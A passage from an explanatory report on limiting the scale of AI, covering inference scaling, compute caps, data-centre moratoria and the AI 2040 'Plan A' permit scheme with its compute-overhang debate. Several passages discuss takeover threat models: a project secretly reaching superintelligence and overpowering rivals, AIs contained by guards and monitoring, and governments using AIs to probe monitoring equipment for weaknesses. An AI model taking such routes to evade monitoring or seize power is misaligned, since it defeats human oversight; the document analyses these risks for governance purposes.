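Everything so far treats the ability of an AI worker as fixed, but a developer can improve a model's answers by using more compute each time it runs. The model may reason for longer before it replies, or make many attempts at a problem whose answer a program can check. If it solves the problem 20% of the time, ten attempts will produce at least one correct solution about 89% of the time. With the same compute, the model could instead attempt ten such problems once each and solve about two.

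In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argued that if developers increasingly gain ability by spending more compute on each answer, the first human-level systems will have less impact than people expect, because they will be costly to run. If each copy needs a hundred times as much compute, the company that trained the system can run only a hundredth as many copies. Many people had assumed that the company would immediately run millions of copies on the chips used for training.

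If each AI worker used a hundred times as many tokens, the OpenAI calculation would give 110,000 workers instead of 11 million. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 could do an hour of a software engineer's work for $1 to $10, while the engineer might cost $50 to $100. With a hundred times as many tokens, the same hour of AI work would cost $100 to $1,000, and most employers would keep the engineer.

People disagree about how long this would last. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026) summarises Ord's concern that harder problems would remain expensive, because developers pay for training once and spread the expense over all users, whereas every request needs its own inference. It also reports Epoch AI's reply that a model matched an eight-month-old score on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, with nearly 90% fewer tokens. Making up for a hundredfold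 cost would take a little over four years if efficiency tripled each year, and less than two if costs fell 13-fold a year. A scale cap might therefore have little to restrain when human-level AI first appeared but a great deal soon afterwards.

Compute can go toward running more AI workers or toward better work from each, which weakens caps on both quantity and capability. A model may stay below a capability cap when a user spends a dollar on a task but exceed it when the user spends a thousand. Ord argued that this undermines rules based on training compute, because a model can become more capable after training without any change to its weights. Even if a capability cap specified how much compute testers may use per task, regulators would still have to stop users from using more.

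A scale cap would limit the total amount of AI work, but a company could use its whole allowance on the few problems that mattered most to it, such as designing a weapon or planning a takeover. A limit on the number of instances would encourage this, because the company could get more from the same number of instances only by making each one think longer. A limit on total compute would at least make the company give up other work to do this.

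Ord also pointed out that companies can use inference during training. A developer can let a model think for a long time, collect its best answers and train the next model to produce them quickly. The new model then has some of the ability that previously required the extra compute, and many more copies of it can run on the same compute. To restrict this, a cap would have to cover the inference companies run for their own research as well as the inference they sell to customers.

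## Which limits on the scale of AI have been proposed?

AI workers are hard to count, so people who want to limit the amount of AI have proposed limiting things that are easier to measure, such as arithmetic operations, chips, megawatts of electricity or the percentage of a company's compute that goes to research. Which quantity is limited determines whom the limit affects and how they could keep growing despite it. One of the most detailed proposals would even increase the amount of AI in use.

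### A cap on each system

Anthony Aguirre proposes two caps on computation in *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human*. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technology, published the essay in 2025. No more than 10^27 FLOP would be allowed to go into any output of an AI model, and no AI system would be allowed to run faster than 10^20 FLOP per second. Governments could adjust both limits later. Aguirre wants to prevent superintelligence, which he thinks nobody could control.

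The appendixes to *Keep the Future Human* explain what would count towards total compute. Regulators would trace each output back through every calculation that could have changed it, including the model's training and the preparation of its data. If a large model wrote the examples that a smaller one trained on, the compute behind the large model would count too. This addresses one of Ord's worries, that companies can use inference during training to transfer abilities that need a lot of compute to a model that needs less. The tracing would stop wherever a person had made a significant change to the material, and trial models that staff rejected would not count.

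Training a model and running it would therefore count toward the same limit. If a developer used 9 × 10^26 FLOP for training, 10^26 FLOP would remain for any one answer. At the maximum speed, the system could work on a problem for a million seconds, or about 12 days, before a person had to step in. The limit would restrict how much compute a user could concentrate on one important problem.

The speed limit itself is high. Aguirre equates 10^18 FLOP per second, very roughly, with 1,000 H100 chips doing inference, so 10^20 comes to about 100,000 H100s. With the number of tokens per chip and per worker assumed for OpenAI, and no idle time, one system at the limit could match:

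100,000 × 750 ÷ 29 ≈ 2.6 million workers

That is more people than work for Walmart, the world's largest private employer. Neither cap restricts how many such systems a company may run. OpenAI's 870,000 H100-equivalents for inference could run eight at once, and the world's stock of AI chips at the end of 2025 could run 120 to 160.

The effect of a speed limit would depend heavily on where one system ends and the next begins. Aguirre treats connected models and software as a single system, so a swarm of agents that pass results to one another would share one limit. If two swarms communicated only through human managers who reworked what they passed on, each would probably have its own limit. A company could then add AI workers indefinitely by dividing them into groups with people in between, though having people there might be useful in itself.

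Aguirre admits that a compute limit is a blunt tool and probably won't prevent AI powerful enough to disrupt society unless the limit is quite low. He therefore also proposes strict legal liability for systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous. Developers could avoid the strictest rules by staying at or below a tenth of both caps. A system of 10,000 H100s would qualify and could still match about 260,000 workers, so the exemption would give companies a reason to run many medium-sized systems instead of one large one.

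He also expects the caps to weaken as algorithms improve. In a study he cites, the computation needed to reach a given performance in image recognition fell 2.5-fold each year, and he accepts that a fixed limit would soon stop being useful if the most capable AI followed the same trend. An international agency could lower the limits to compensate. No government has adopted either cap. The nearest precedent is an American executive order of 2023, since rescinded, which required developers to register models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.

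### A cap on each country's total

A cap on total compute would remove the option of adding more systems. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) lists such a cap among ways to keep the balance of power between states stable. The report is the last of three that Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned on a proposed security processor for AI chips. The processor would let a chip's owner prove what the chip had computed or stop it from running forbidden work.

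Aarne and Petrie worry that AI could speed up one country's economy and research until rivals had no practical way to catch up, and that fear of this might lead the rivals to take drastic action first. The first limits they list are caps on what goes into a model, such as its size, its training data or the FLOP used. These would be fairly easy to check, but a state with more compute could still run more AIs as researchers, which would find better algorithms for the permitted models.

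Capping what models can do would prevent this more reliably, if testers could design tests that nobody could cheat. Aarne and Petrie warn that even then, a country with more compute or more efficient algorithms could gain economic and military advantages by deploying equally good models more widely. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the current American compute advantage over China at nine to one, and argues that it lets the United States run more AI workers in its economy and, if needed, its armed forces. If both countries ran the same model on the same share of their chips, the United States would have nine times as many AI workers.

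A cap on all deployed data-centre compute addresses the number of AI workers directly. Aarne and Petrie think governments could enforce it by tracking chips through the supply chain, without the special processor. They don't propose a level for the cap, and it would be hard to agree on one. If the United States and China both froze their compute at today's level, the American advantage would remain. If both had to stay at China's present level, the United States would have to switch off almost 90% of its AI chips. Each country could also still use its allowance for whatever it liked and find ways to get more work from each chip.

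They call such guarantees "a big ask" because a leading country would give up a very large technological advantage. It would probably prefer to promise only that it will not threaten others, for example by developing technology that undermines their nuclear deterrents. Weaker countries may still want a cap on compute, because they might be too far behind to bargain by the time someone invented an unforeseen weapon.

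Two more proposals on the list would limit quantity. States could give one another a veto over large new deployments of existing models, mainly as leverage in negotiations. They could also agree to keep their armed forces at roughly their present size, which would rule out building huge fleets of drones. Other countries could check compliance fairly easily. However, a government might convert civilian drones to military use, and AI could strengthen an army's hacking or planning without any new machines.

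### A cap on the share of compute used for research

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, AI Futures Project, 2026) proposes capping the percentage of a company's compute used to improve AI, without limiting its total compute. In its example, a company starts with most of its chips in research and moves them to other uses.

| Use of compute | Without the cap | With the cap |
|---|---|---|
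| Research that improves AI's capabilities | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Monitors that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Safety and other research that adds little capability | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The remaining 1 or 2% appears to be customer work that the company later uses as training data, which Dean and Larsen count as capabilities research. Their definition covers experiments on algorithms, generating and filtering data, training more capable models, and running AI agents inside the company to do any of this. It also includes work that improves both safety and capabilities.

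The cap slows AI development because human and AI researchers both need compute to test their ideas. But companies would use the freed chips to serve customers. In the example, compute for customers rises 2.7-fold, so a company with 2 million H100-equivalents would go from using 380,000 of them for customers to using just over a million. Under the assumptions used for OpenAI, the number of AI workers available to customers would grow from about 5 million to 13 million without the company buying any more chips. The cap would therefore increase the amount of AI being run, which a scale cap is meant to limit.

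Larsen and Dean (2026), writing on their project's blog, roughly estimate that capping research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. A simple calculation gives a similar answer. Cutting research from 64% to 15% of compute is a 4.3-fold reduction, and OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. If that growth continued, the research compute of a company under the cap would stay about a year behind where it would otherwise have been.

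The calculation also shows that research would continue to grow. Because the cap is a percentage, a company that doubled its chips could double its research, which gives it another reason to build data centres. Larsen and Dean think a year is probably too short to prevent AI from taking control, and want governments to use the year to prepare something more durable. They suggest either Plan A, which would ration compute and robots through permits, or Plan S, an international halt. They published quickly and are not very confident in any single detail.

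Companies could begin by voluntarily publishing a compute allocation disclosure, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to check. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every pacing rule depends on such disclosures, because a company could otherwise do forbidden work on chips that nobody monitors. According to elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, a cap on AI R&D compute is about as good as, or slightly better than, a rule that delays the use of new models for research, and the two would work best together.

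In Dean and Larsen's example, most of the compute taken from research goes to customers. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) asks whether a developer should instead move compute from its customers to safety research. In the baseline version of Gan's economic model, doing so early lowers an assumed 75% chance of catastrophe to 51%. The best rule that also cuts capabilities research lowers it by at most one more percentage point. These percentages depend on the model's assumptions, but they suggest that a regulator could gain some safety by reducing the amount of AI in use and freeing chips for safety research.

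### An international halt

Plan S comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects superhuman AI built with current methods to cause a catastrophe. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China restrict the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research until development can continue safely. People would keep access to current, safe AI applications.

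The halt therefore limits training more than use. Companies could keep running today's models, and chips no longer used for training could probably run more copies of them. Plan S would keep those copies at roughly today's level of ability, which is a much lower ceiling than the level of top human experts in Kokotajlo's scenario.

In its report, MIRI concedes that the agreement would give up the American lead in AI, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and risk leaking sensitive information to inspectors. MIRI accepts these drawbacks because it considers a race to superintelligence more dangerous. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) still describes the text as an example of what governments could sign.

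### Moratoria on building data centres

Pauses on building data centres are the only limits on this list that governments have put into force. Most supporters of these pauses worry about electricity bills, water, noise and pollution, but a pause limits the growth of compute whatever the reason for it.

New York was the first state to impose a moratorium on new data centers. In June 2026 its legislature passed a bill with a one-year halt on permits (French, *New York lawmakers pass first-in-nation data center moratorium*, 2026). On 14 July Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order that halts new projects needing more than 50 megawatts while officials study their effects (Data Center Watch, *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*, 2026). The order lasts up to a year (ABC News, *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers*, 2026).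 On 2 December a stricter bill was on its way to the governor's desk (Dalban, *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far*, 2026).

Maine's legislature approved a moratorium on data centres earlier in 2026, but the governor vetoed it. The governor of Texas had introduced one by August, and KERA News' *Texas governor's data center moratorium prompts calls for special legislative session* (2026) reported that critics wanted the legislature to pass laws on data centres as well.

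Towns and counties have gone much further. By October, nearly 500 communities had paused or banned data centres (ABC 10 News San Diego, *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers*, 2026). On 3 November, 41 local measures in ten states went to a vote, and voters favoured restrictions in all but one (Trapnell, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, 2026). Some Ohio towns banned only data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, while others banned all data centres.

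These rules have had little effect on the total so far. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reports that 2.3 gigawatts of capacity has been held up, about 6% of the 38 gigawatts that companies expected to bring online in 2027. A developer turned away by one county can also build in another.

A threshold in megawatts also allows a lot of AI. If each H100 needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its server and cooling, a 50-megawatt site could run about 36,000 of them. On the assumptions used for OpenAI, and with no idle time, these chips could match about 900,000 workers. Owners of existing data centres can also replace old chips with new ones that do more work for the same electricity.

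A national moratorium would be harder to avoid. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have introduced a bill to stop the construction of AI data centres until Congress passes a law that protects the public from the dangers of AI. The bill therefore addresses AI itself as well as the local nuisances that data centres cause. Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026) reported that a group of House Democrats called for the bill's passage on 17 November, two weeks after their party won majorities in both chambers. The bill has not become law, and the Trump administration wants more data centres.

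The idea has some Republican support. Senator Josh Hawley called for a moratorium in November, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). The economist Matt Hasan told the magazine that a national halt would be "a blunt and economically costly response" and that developers should pay for the power they need instead. He added that many politicians who want to hold the industry to account would not vote to stop construction. A national halt would leave existing data centres running and would not prevent American companies from building abroad.

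| Proposal | What it counts | Whom it binds | What it leaves free | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre's two caps | FLOP behind each output, and FLOP per second of each system | Companies that develop or host AI | The number of systems | Proposal |
| Aarne and Petrie's cap on total compute | All deployed data-centre compute | States | What each state does with its chips, and how efficiently | Idea without a number |
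| Dean and Larsen's reallocation | Share of compute spent on capabilities research | AI companies | Total compute and the number of AI workers serving customers | Proposal |
| MIRI's Plan S | Scale of training, and dangerous research | Countries that join | Use of current AI applications | Draft agreement |
| Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill | New AI data centres | Builders in the United States | Existing data centres and building abroad | Before Congress |
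| New York's executive order | New projects above 50 megawatts | Builders in New York | Smaller and existing sites, and other states | In force for up to a year from July 2026 |
| Local pauses and bans | New data centres, in some places only large ones | Builders in nearly 500 communities | Building elsewhere | Enacted, with little effect on the national total |

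## How would permits for compute and robots work, and what if the agreement failed?

Unlike these proposals, *AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, describes an agreement that would limit both how capable AI becomes and how much of it people run. Under its main proposal, Plan A, the United States and China would hold AI at the level of top human experts for several years and ration new chips and robots through permits. Kokotajlo's figure of 85% growth during an agreed pause comes from this scenario.

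Plan A is a recommendation in the form of a story, not a forecast. Its six authors assume that governments take their advice, then try to predict year by year what would happen. They put the chance that something like it will happen at 5 to 20%, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo. He thinks that even if governments adopted it, the chance of total catastrophe would be about 15%, but he knows of no better plan. A day after the scenario's release, Larsen (2026) listed its open questions in *Plan A* and argued that rival proposals are so abstract that nobody has explored their trade-offs in depth.

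### A ceiling that rises and then stops

In the scenario, the two countries reach an agreement in 2029. Without it, superintelligence would arrive in 2030, according to the AI Futures Project's announcement. Each country moves nearly all its AI chips into data centres that the other can inspect. Companies still train models and sell access to them, but there is a ceiling on how capable the models can be, which both governments raise at the same rate.

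In the mid-2030s, when AI is about as good as a top human expert in almost every profession, the governments stop raising the ceiling. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote parts of the scenario, says that billions of expert-level AIs then work on how to make more capable systems safe. Guards, monitoring software and AIs from other companies keep them inside their data centres. If nobody has solved the problem by 2040, the pause can continue.

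During the rise, AI improves mainly because companies train bigger models on more chips. Researchers may still look for better algorithms, but they must publish what they find, and a consortium of governments decides which algorithms are too dangerous to use. This would partly fix the weakness of a fixed cap on compute. If the consortium also blocked algorithms that let each chip run more AI workers, the AI workforce would grow roughly in step with the number of chips.

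Kokotajlo names four principles behind Plan A: buying time, publishing AI research, spreading AI across many companies and countries, and keeping progress reversible. Limiting the amount of AI is not one of them. The governments in the scenario add that limit later, because growth becomes so fast that it frightens them. The plan is therefore mainly a cap on capability, with a cap on scale added to control the resulting boom.

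### Permits for chips and robots

Once AI can do most desk work, the supply of chips and robots determines how fast the economy grows. More chips mean more AI engineers and managers, and more robots mean more builders and factory workers, including some that build more chip factories and robots. In 2032, the governments in the scenario restrict industry that relies on AI to special economic zones, where inspectors from all the participating countries can see what each factory makes. Alexander's reasons are that someone might use technology that cures cancer to make a biological weapon, and that a country that grew much faster than its rival might soon be able to crush it.

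The governments also cap the production of robots and compute at fourfold growth a year. A company needs a permit to add either, and can buy one from another company with one to spare. For 2032, the American cap is 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents. Demand for robots is so high that a permit for one robot costs about $200,000.

According to Antoine Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, governments auction the permits and pay citizens a dividend from the proceeds. By a rough calculation, if the American government sold all 80 million robot permits at $200,000 each, it would raise $16 trillion, or about $47,000 for each of some 340 million Americans. That is close to the scenario's $45,000 dividend for 2032. If permits lasted for years, the government could sell new ones only for the 60 million robots added since the year before, raising $12 trillion.

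In Alexander's account, the dividend instead starts at $25,000 a person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, because it is tied to the production of compute. These amounts are adjusted for a steep fall in prices. An economy that grew by 85% a year would be only 3.4 times as large after two years, so most of the dividend's 64-fold rise must come from that adjustment. Tying the dividend to compute would also make the cap harder to tighten, because every voter would gain when the government issued more permits.

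The price of a permit depends on what a robot can earn beyond the cost of building and running it. A robot that did $20-an-hour work for 6,000 hours a year would bring in $120,000 a year. That would cover a $200,000 permit in less than two years, so the price looks low. But 80 million robots would be equal in number to about half the current American workforce, and some may each do the work of more than one person. They would probably push down the price of the work they do, and therefore the price of a permit.

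Governments would also have to define what needs a permit. An H100-equivalent is a fairly clear unit, and the plan mostly leaves ordinary electronics alone. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* points out that an H100 costs about $40,000, so a cheaper phone or laptop does not contain one. Robots are harder to count because their output differs enormously. If a warehouse trolley, a self-driving lorry and a humanoid robot that can do any manual job each needed one permit, companies would build the largest and fastest robots they could. Similarly, a limit on the number of AI instances would encourage companies to make each one think longer.

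### One doubling or fourfold growth

The Plan A scenario lets production of compute and robots grow at most fourfold a year, which is two doublings. Under that limit, the economy roughly doubles each year, with American output growing by a little over 80% a year from 2033 to 2039. Kokotajlo was referring to this economic growth when he said in the interview that governments would limit growth to about one doubling a year.

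In the production formula from earlier, with other equipment and human labour held fixed, fourfold growth in AI labour would multiply output by:

4^(2s/3), where s is the share of tasks that AI and robots can do

If machines could do every task, output would grow by about 150% in a year. If they could do two thirds of tasks, it would grow by 85%, and if they could do half, by about 60%. The formula behind these figures is only a rough guide, because robots are equipment as well as labour, but it gives an idea of how a fourfold limit on machines can lead to slightly less than a doubling of output.

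The fourfold limit matters mostly in the early years. In the scenario figures Tom Davidson quotes in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, the stock of compute grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, a period that begins before the cap does, and by only 26% to 100% a year from 2034 to 2040.

### How loose the cap is

A cap of fourfold growth a year would not restrict chip production today. Epoch AI has found that the world's AI computing capacity doubles about every seven months, or grows 3.3-fold a year. The scenario *Europe 2031*, which assumes slower growth than AI 2027 did, puts the present rate at 2.2-fold and expects it to fall to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because chip factories cannot get enough of the machines that print circuits onto silicon. On either estimate, companies could keep expanding at today's rate without using every permit.

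The cap on robots is further from binding. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* found that production doubles about every three years on average across all types of robot, whereas the cap would allow it to double every six months. A shortage of one precision component limits the output of humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year, 30 times as many as factories now make. Building 80 million at 500,000 a year would take 160 years. Epoch AI expects suppliers to raise this limit, but they would have to do so very quickly to reach the scenario's figure by 2032.

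So the cap could bind only if AI had already removed most of today's obstacles to making chips and robots. Even then, it would allow a great deal of AI. Five billion H100-equivalents is more than 300 times the world's total at the end of 2025. If they ran AI workers under the assumptions used for OpenAI, with half their time idle, they could do the work of about 65 billion people. In practice, some would be used for training or research, and a more capable model might need more compute per worker.

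An economy growing 85% a year doubles in less than 14 months. The fastest-growing East Asian economies of the twentieth century took about six years to double at their peak rates. From 2032 to 2039, growth of 80% a year would multiply American output about 60-fold. Kokotajlo expects people to find the period bewildering and frightening, and in the scenario only 8% of Americans still have paid jobs in 2036 and 2037. By comparison, in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed by 2030.

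Many readers have found these growth figures implausible. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thezvi's survey of the responses, lists excessive economic optimism among the ten main criticisms. It calls the figures too optimistic but not crazy, and concludes that the plan would still work with much less growth. The capability ceiling and the inspections do not depend on rapid growth, but the dividend does, because nobody would pay $200,000 for a robot permit if factories could not build as many robots as the cap allowed.

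If growth stays near the 4 to 5% that Moll and Imas consider reasonable, the cap will never bind and permits will cost almost nothing. The system would then provide insurance for little more than the cost of the zones and the inspectors. Some people in the industry expect growth closer to that in the scenario. Moll and Imas quote an Anthropic researcher who advised people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s. If that researcher is right, the permits would slow growth, but a government could still face a transformed economy every few years.

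### What builds up under the ceiling

Davidson's main objection to Plan A is that it stops AI from becoming more capable while the means of improving it keep accumulating. He compares this to stopping a fire outside a city and then filling the city with dry wooden buildings. If the governments stopped enforcing the ceiling, companies could switch their chips to AI research all at once. This reserve of computing power is called a compute overhang.

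Its size follows from how fast the stock of chips grows. By 2033 the world in the scenario has about 100 times as much compute as in 2030, and by 2040 it has about 100 times as much again. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. In general, if compute has grown by a factor C since the ceiling came in:

speed-up = 5^(log₁₀ C)

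With 100 times the compute, an explosion would run 25 times as fast, and with 10,000 times the compute, about 600 times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Kokotajlo worries about the same thing, although in the interview he spoke of a smaller increase in compute, 10 or 100 times.

These figures extrapolate a long way from an uncertain estimate. Using more chips does not always produce results sooner, because some experiments must run in sequence and some training runs need a minimum amount of time. An explosion that takes half a day is therefore hard to believe. But even at a tenth of the speed-up estimated for 2040, a year's progress would take about six days, leaving governments very little time to respond.

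Unused algorithms would add to the overhang. Because researchers have to publish their work, a company or country that broke the agreement could look up every banned method, adopt them all at once, and gain a large advantage over anyone still following the rules.

More and more companies and countries would also have enough chips to take part. Plan A spreads AI widely so that nobody has a monopoly, and any of the new participants might cheat. Davidson thinks that a single project could secretly reach superintelligence within a week and then overpower everyone else. A government that feared this would be tempted to go first, which would make the pause unstable even if nobody wanted to end it.

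How much this matters depends on how dangerous AI would be without an agreement. The comparison is between that risk and:

risk with the agreement = (chance it fails × risk after it fails) + (chance it holds × risk while it holds)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agreement has a 30% chance of failing and that the risk of catastrophe is 2% if it holds. If the risk without any agreement were 70%, and a breakdown with a large overhang raised it to 90%, the agreement would cut the total risk to about 28%. If the risk without an agreement were only 10%, perhaps because a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion, and a breakdown raised it to 40%, the total would be about 13%, so the agreement would have made things worse. The more likely someone thinks AI is to turn out safely without an agreement, the more an overhang could add to the risk they expect. Davidson makes the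 same point with estimates of 99% and 10%.

The overhang is the best reason to limit the stock of chips as well as the ability of the models. A capability cap alone lets companies build up compute for years, which makes it more dangerous if the cap fails. Plan A's scale cap does not solve this because it still lets the stock grow too quickly.

### Destroying the chips if the agreement fails

Plan A addresses the problem, which Davidson had raised in comments on a draft. It proposes that new chips should not survive a breakdown of the agreement. The United States and China would each place their new data centres where the other could destroy them, an arrangement the paper calls mutually assured compute destruction.

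In the scenario, the United States builds data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China builds its own in Canada. Attacking a data centre in a third country would be less likely to start a war than bombing the rival's own territory. Each country's chips would also stop working unless they kept receiving encrypted messages from the other country. If China detected that the United States had broken the agreement, it would stop sending the messages and destroy the American data centres in Mongolia.

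Each country would keep a reserve of chips out of the other's reach, about as large as its stock before the agreement. If the agreement broke down, they could start racing again, but with roughly 2029 levels of compute. The explosion would then be no faster than without a deal, except that the newly published algorithms would still be available. Any progress on safety would also remain.

This could only work if each country noticed cheating almost immediately. If an explosion took two weeks and inspectors needed several days to confirm a violation, the cheating country might already have a decisive lead. It could also copy its new models and algorithms elsewhere before losing its data centres. Davidson adds that a government might use millions of expert-level AIs to look for weaknesses in the monitoring equipment, and proposes that all AIs refuse to help with this.

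The attack would also have to succeed quickly. A government planning to cheat could prepare troops to defend its data centres, and might have secretly disabled the shutdown mechanism in its chips. Davidson suggests keeping each country's armed forces away from its own data centres. A third power would complicate matters further. If Europe built data centres within China's reach, the United States would have to rely on China to destroy them, and China and Europe might cheat together.

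Davidson's main doubt is whether a government would carry out the punishment. Nuclear deterrence works because a country that launches its weapons expects the other to launch in return, which discourages both from attacking. With data centres, the same expectation would discourage a country from punishing its rival, since the rival would destroy that country's data centres in return.

Suppose the United States cheated and China found out. If China attacked, both countries would lose almost all their new chips, and the United States might still have the copied models that gave it the lead. If China did nothing, it could join the race with its data centres intact. Attacking would cause a certain and immediate economic disaster to prevent a runaway explosion that might not happen. China's leaders would probably attack only if they were very worried about losing control of AI, and the leaders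 who had signed the agreement might no longer be in office.

The disaster would also go far beyond data centres. If chip factories survived, a country could soon replace what it had lost, and if its robots survived, they could build new factories, so the special economic zones are targets as well. Since most of the economy would have moved into these zones by the late 2030s, carrying out the threat would destroy most of the economy. To illustrate the pressure leaders would face, Davidson notes that Nvidia successfully lobbied the American government against export controls on its chips, when much less was at stake.

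As a remedy, he suggests having reliable AI systems destroy the data centres when they detect a violation, without a human decision. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could destroy most of the world's industry. It would also give AI systems the power to launch military strikes, which many supporters of a capability cap would want to avoid.

Others have questioned whether the scenario's politics are realistic. The thezvi survey quotes Kyle Corbitt, who could not imagine Canadian voters allowing China to build thousands of data centres in their country because it would make a convenient target. According to the survey, this is not an especially hard part of the plan, provided the money is good enough. Canada and Mongolia would earn rent, but they would have to accept that another country might bomb installations on their soil.

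### Speed may not be the main danger

Davidson's case assumes that a faster explosion would be much more dangerous, but there are reasons to doubt this. The outcome may depend mostly on how much people know about making AI safe when the explosion begins. If the agreement broke down in 2036, enormous numbers of expert-level AIs would already have done several years of research. Even if the explosion that followed went 100 times as fast as one in 2030, people might have far better tools to control what they were building.

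An explosion also need not run at full speed. The people in charge can stop to test a model, and a well-designed AI might advise them to slow down. They would not have to use every chip for research, and whether they did would depend on how much they feared that a rival was about to overtake them.

The agreement may also become harder to break over time. In the scenario, researchers develop dependable lie detectors for both AI and people by 2037. Officials could then ask a rival's leaders whether they were cheating, and a refusal to take the test would be suspicious. If this worked, the risk of a breakdown would decline as the overhang grew. However, the tests would not help in the early 2030s, and a government that intended to break the agreement might withdraw from them first.

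These replies are more convincing for the danger of losing control of AI than for a rapid power shift. Safety research helps whoever runs an intelligence explosion to control the result, but it doesn't help everyone else respond to that country or company. If one project gained superintelligence in a week, its rivals would have only a week to notice and object, however well it had learned to align its AI. Kokotajlo also thinks that a few months would probably be too short to solve alignment even with expert-level AI, because new kinds of model would bring new problems and some faults would stay hidden until it was too late. If the agreement broke down, there might be weeks or less to find out whether the earlier research still applied.

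### A tighter cap

A breakdown of the agreement would be less dangerous if governments allowed fewer chips. The table below shows the effect of capping the yearly growth of chips and robots at different rates, using the AI Futures Project's estimate of the speed-up. Its output figures use the scenario's relationship between machines and output, in which fourfold growth in machines produces about 85% growth in output. The last two columns give the length of an explosion that would have taken a year before the agreement.

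| Permitted growth of chips and robots | Growth in output per year from added machines | Explosion after a breakdown in year 3 | Explosion after a breakdown in year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 12 months | 12 months |
| 25% a year | 10% | 7½ months | 5½ months |
| Doubling each year | 36% | 12 weeks | 5 weeks |
| Fourfold each year | 85% | 3 weeks | 3 days |

The table covers only the overhang from chips. New algorithms could still make an explosion faster, even if nobody built another data centre.

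On these figures, governments could shrink the overhang a great deal without giving up rapid growth. A limit of 25% a year would lengthen the warning in the third year from three weeks to more than seven months, and the economy could still grow by about 10% a year from added machines alone. That growth is faster than Moll and Imas expect with no cap. But after five years, an economy growing by 10% a year would be 1.6 times its original size, compared with almost 22 times at 85% a year.

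A tighter cap might also fail sooner. Alexander points out that the treaties limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons lasted some decades before lapsing in 2026, and that the nuclear agreement with Iran survived barely two years. If a deal on AI postponed most of the benefits, citizens and companies would have less reason to defend it. Under Plan A, by contrast, each voter would receive a dividend from the first years of the boom. Plan A rejects a full shutdown such as Plan S partly on the grounds that it would be unstable and hard for governments to accept.

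The two effects work against each other in the formula for risk. In the invented example, where the risk without any agreement is 10%, a loose cap led to a total risk of about 13%. Suppose a tighter cap lowered the risk after a breakdown from 40% to 15%. It would then be safer than the loose cap unless the chance of a breakdown rose from 30% to almost 90%. Other numbers could easily reverse this result. For example, if researchers needed a large AI workforce to solve alignment, a tight cap would also leave more risk while the agreement held.

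Secret projects are another reason to allow some growth. Inspectors would miss a few chips, and a hidden stock of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be insignificant if there were billions of legal ones. If governments had frozen the world's total at 14 million, the same stock would be almost 1% of it, and a country that used it without restrictions might gain a real advantage. Alexander expects that a country that hid 1.5% of the world's chips in Plan A would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion. Better chips and algorithms would help a secret project over time, so he wants the agreement to achieve its purpose within a decade or two.

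Davidson's alternative to Plan A is to stop building chips and chip factories and let AI improve slowly through better algorithms. This would remove the overhang from chips, but it has two serious drawbacks. Algorithms are easier to steal than data centres, so secret projects would benefit more. AI that improves through more compute is also probably easier to supervise, because a very large model can reason in sentences people can read, whereas a smaller one might need to reason in internal strings of numbers that people can't interpret. Davidson considers this a major advantage of Plan A but is unsure which approach is safer overall.

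He still leans towards limiting chips first, because that choice is easier to reverse. If governments found they could not understand or control the new algorithms, they could allow more data centres, although these would take some time to build. If they allowed the data centres first and then found they could not detect cheating, they would have to tear down some of the most valuable property in the world, and its owners and everyone who received a dividend from it would have strong reasons to object.

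## Would limits on scale stop one country or company from pulling ahead?

A government might cap how much AI is run to slow everyone down, giving rivals, courts and legislatures more time to respond to each change. It might also want to stop any country or company from becoming several times as strong as the others. A cap can slow everyone down and still leave the leader as far ahead as before.

Suppose country A has 5 million AI workers, country B has 1 million, and a treaty lets each country's number grow at most fourfold a year. If both grow as fast as the treaty allows, after two years A has 80 million and B has 16 million, so A still has five times as many. The United States has about five times as much compute as China. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) put 75% of the total performance in its dataset in the United States and 15% in China.

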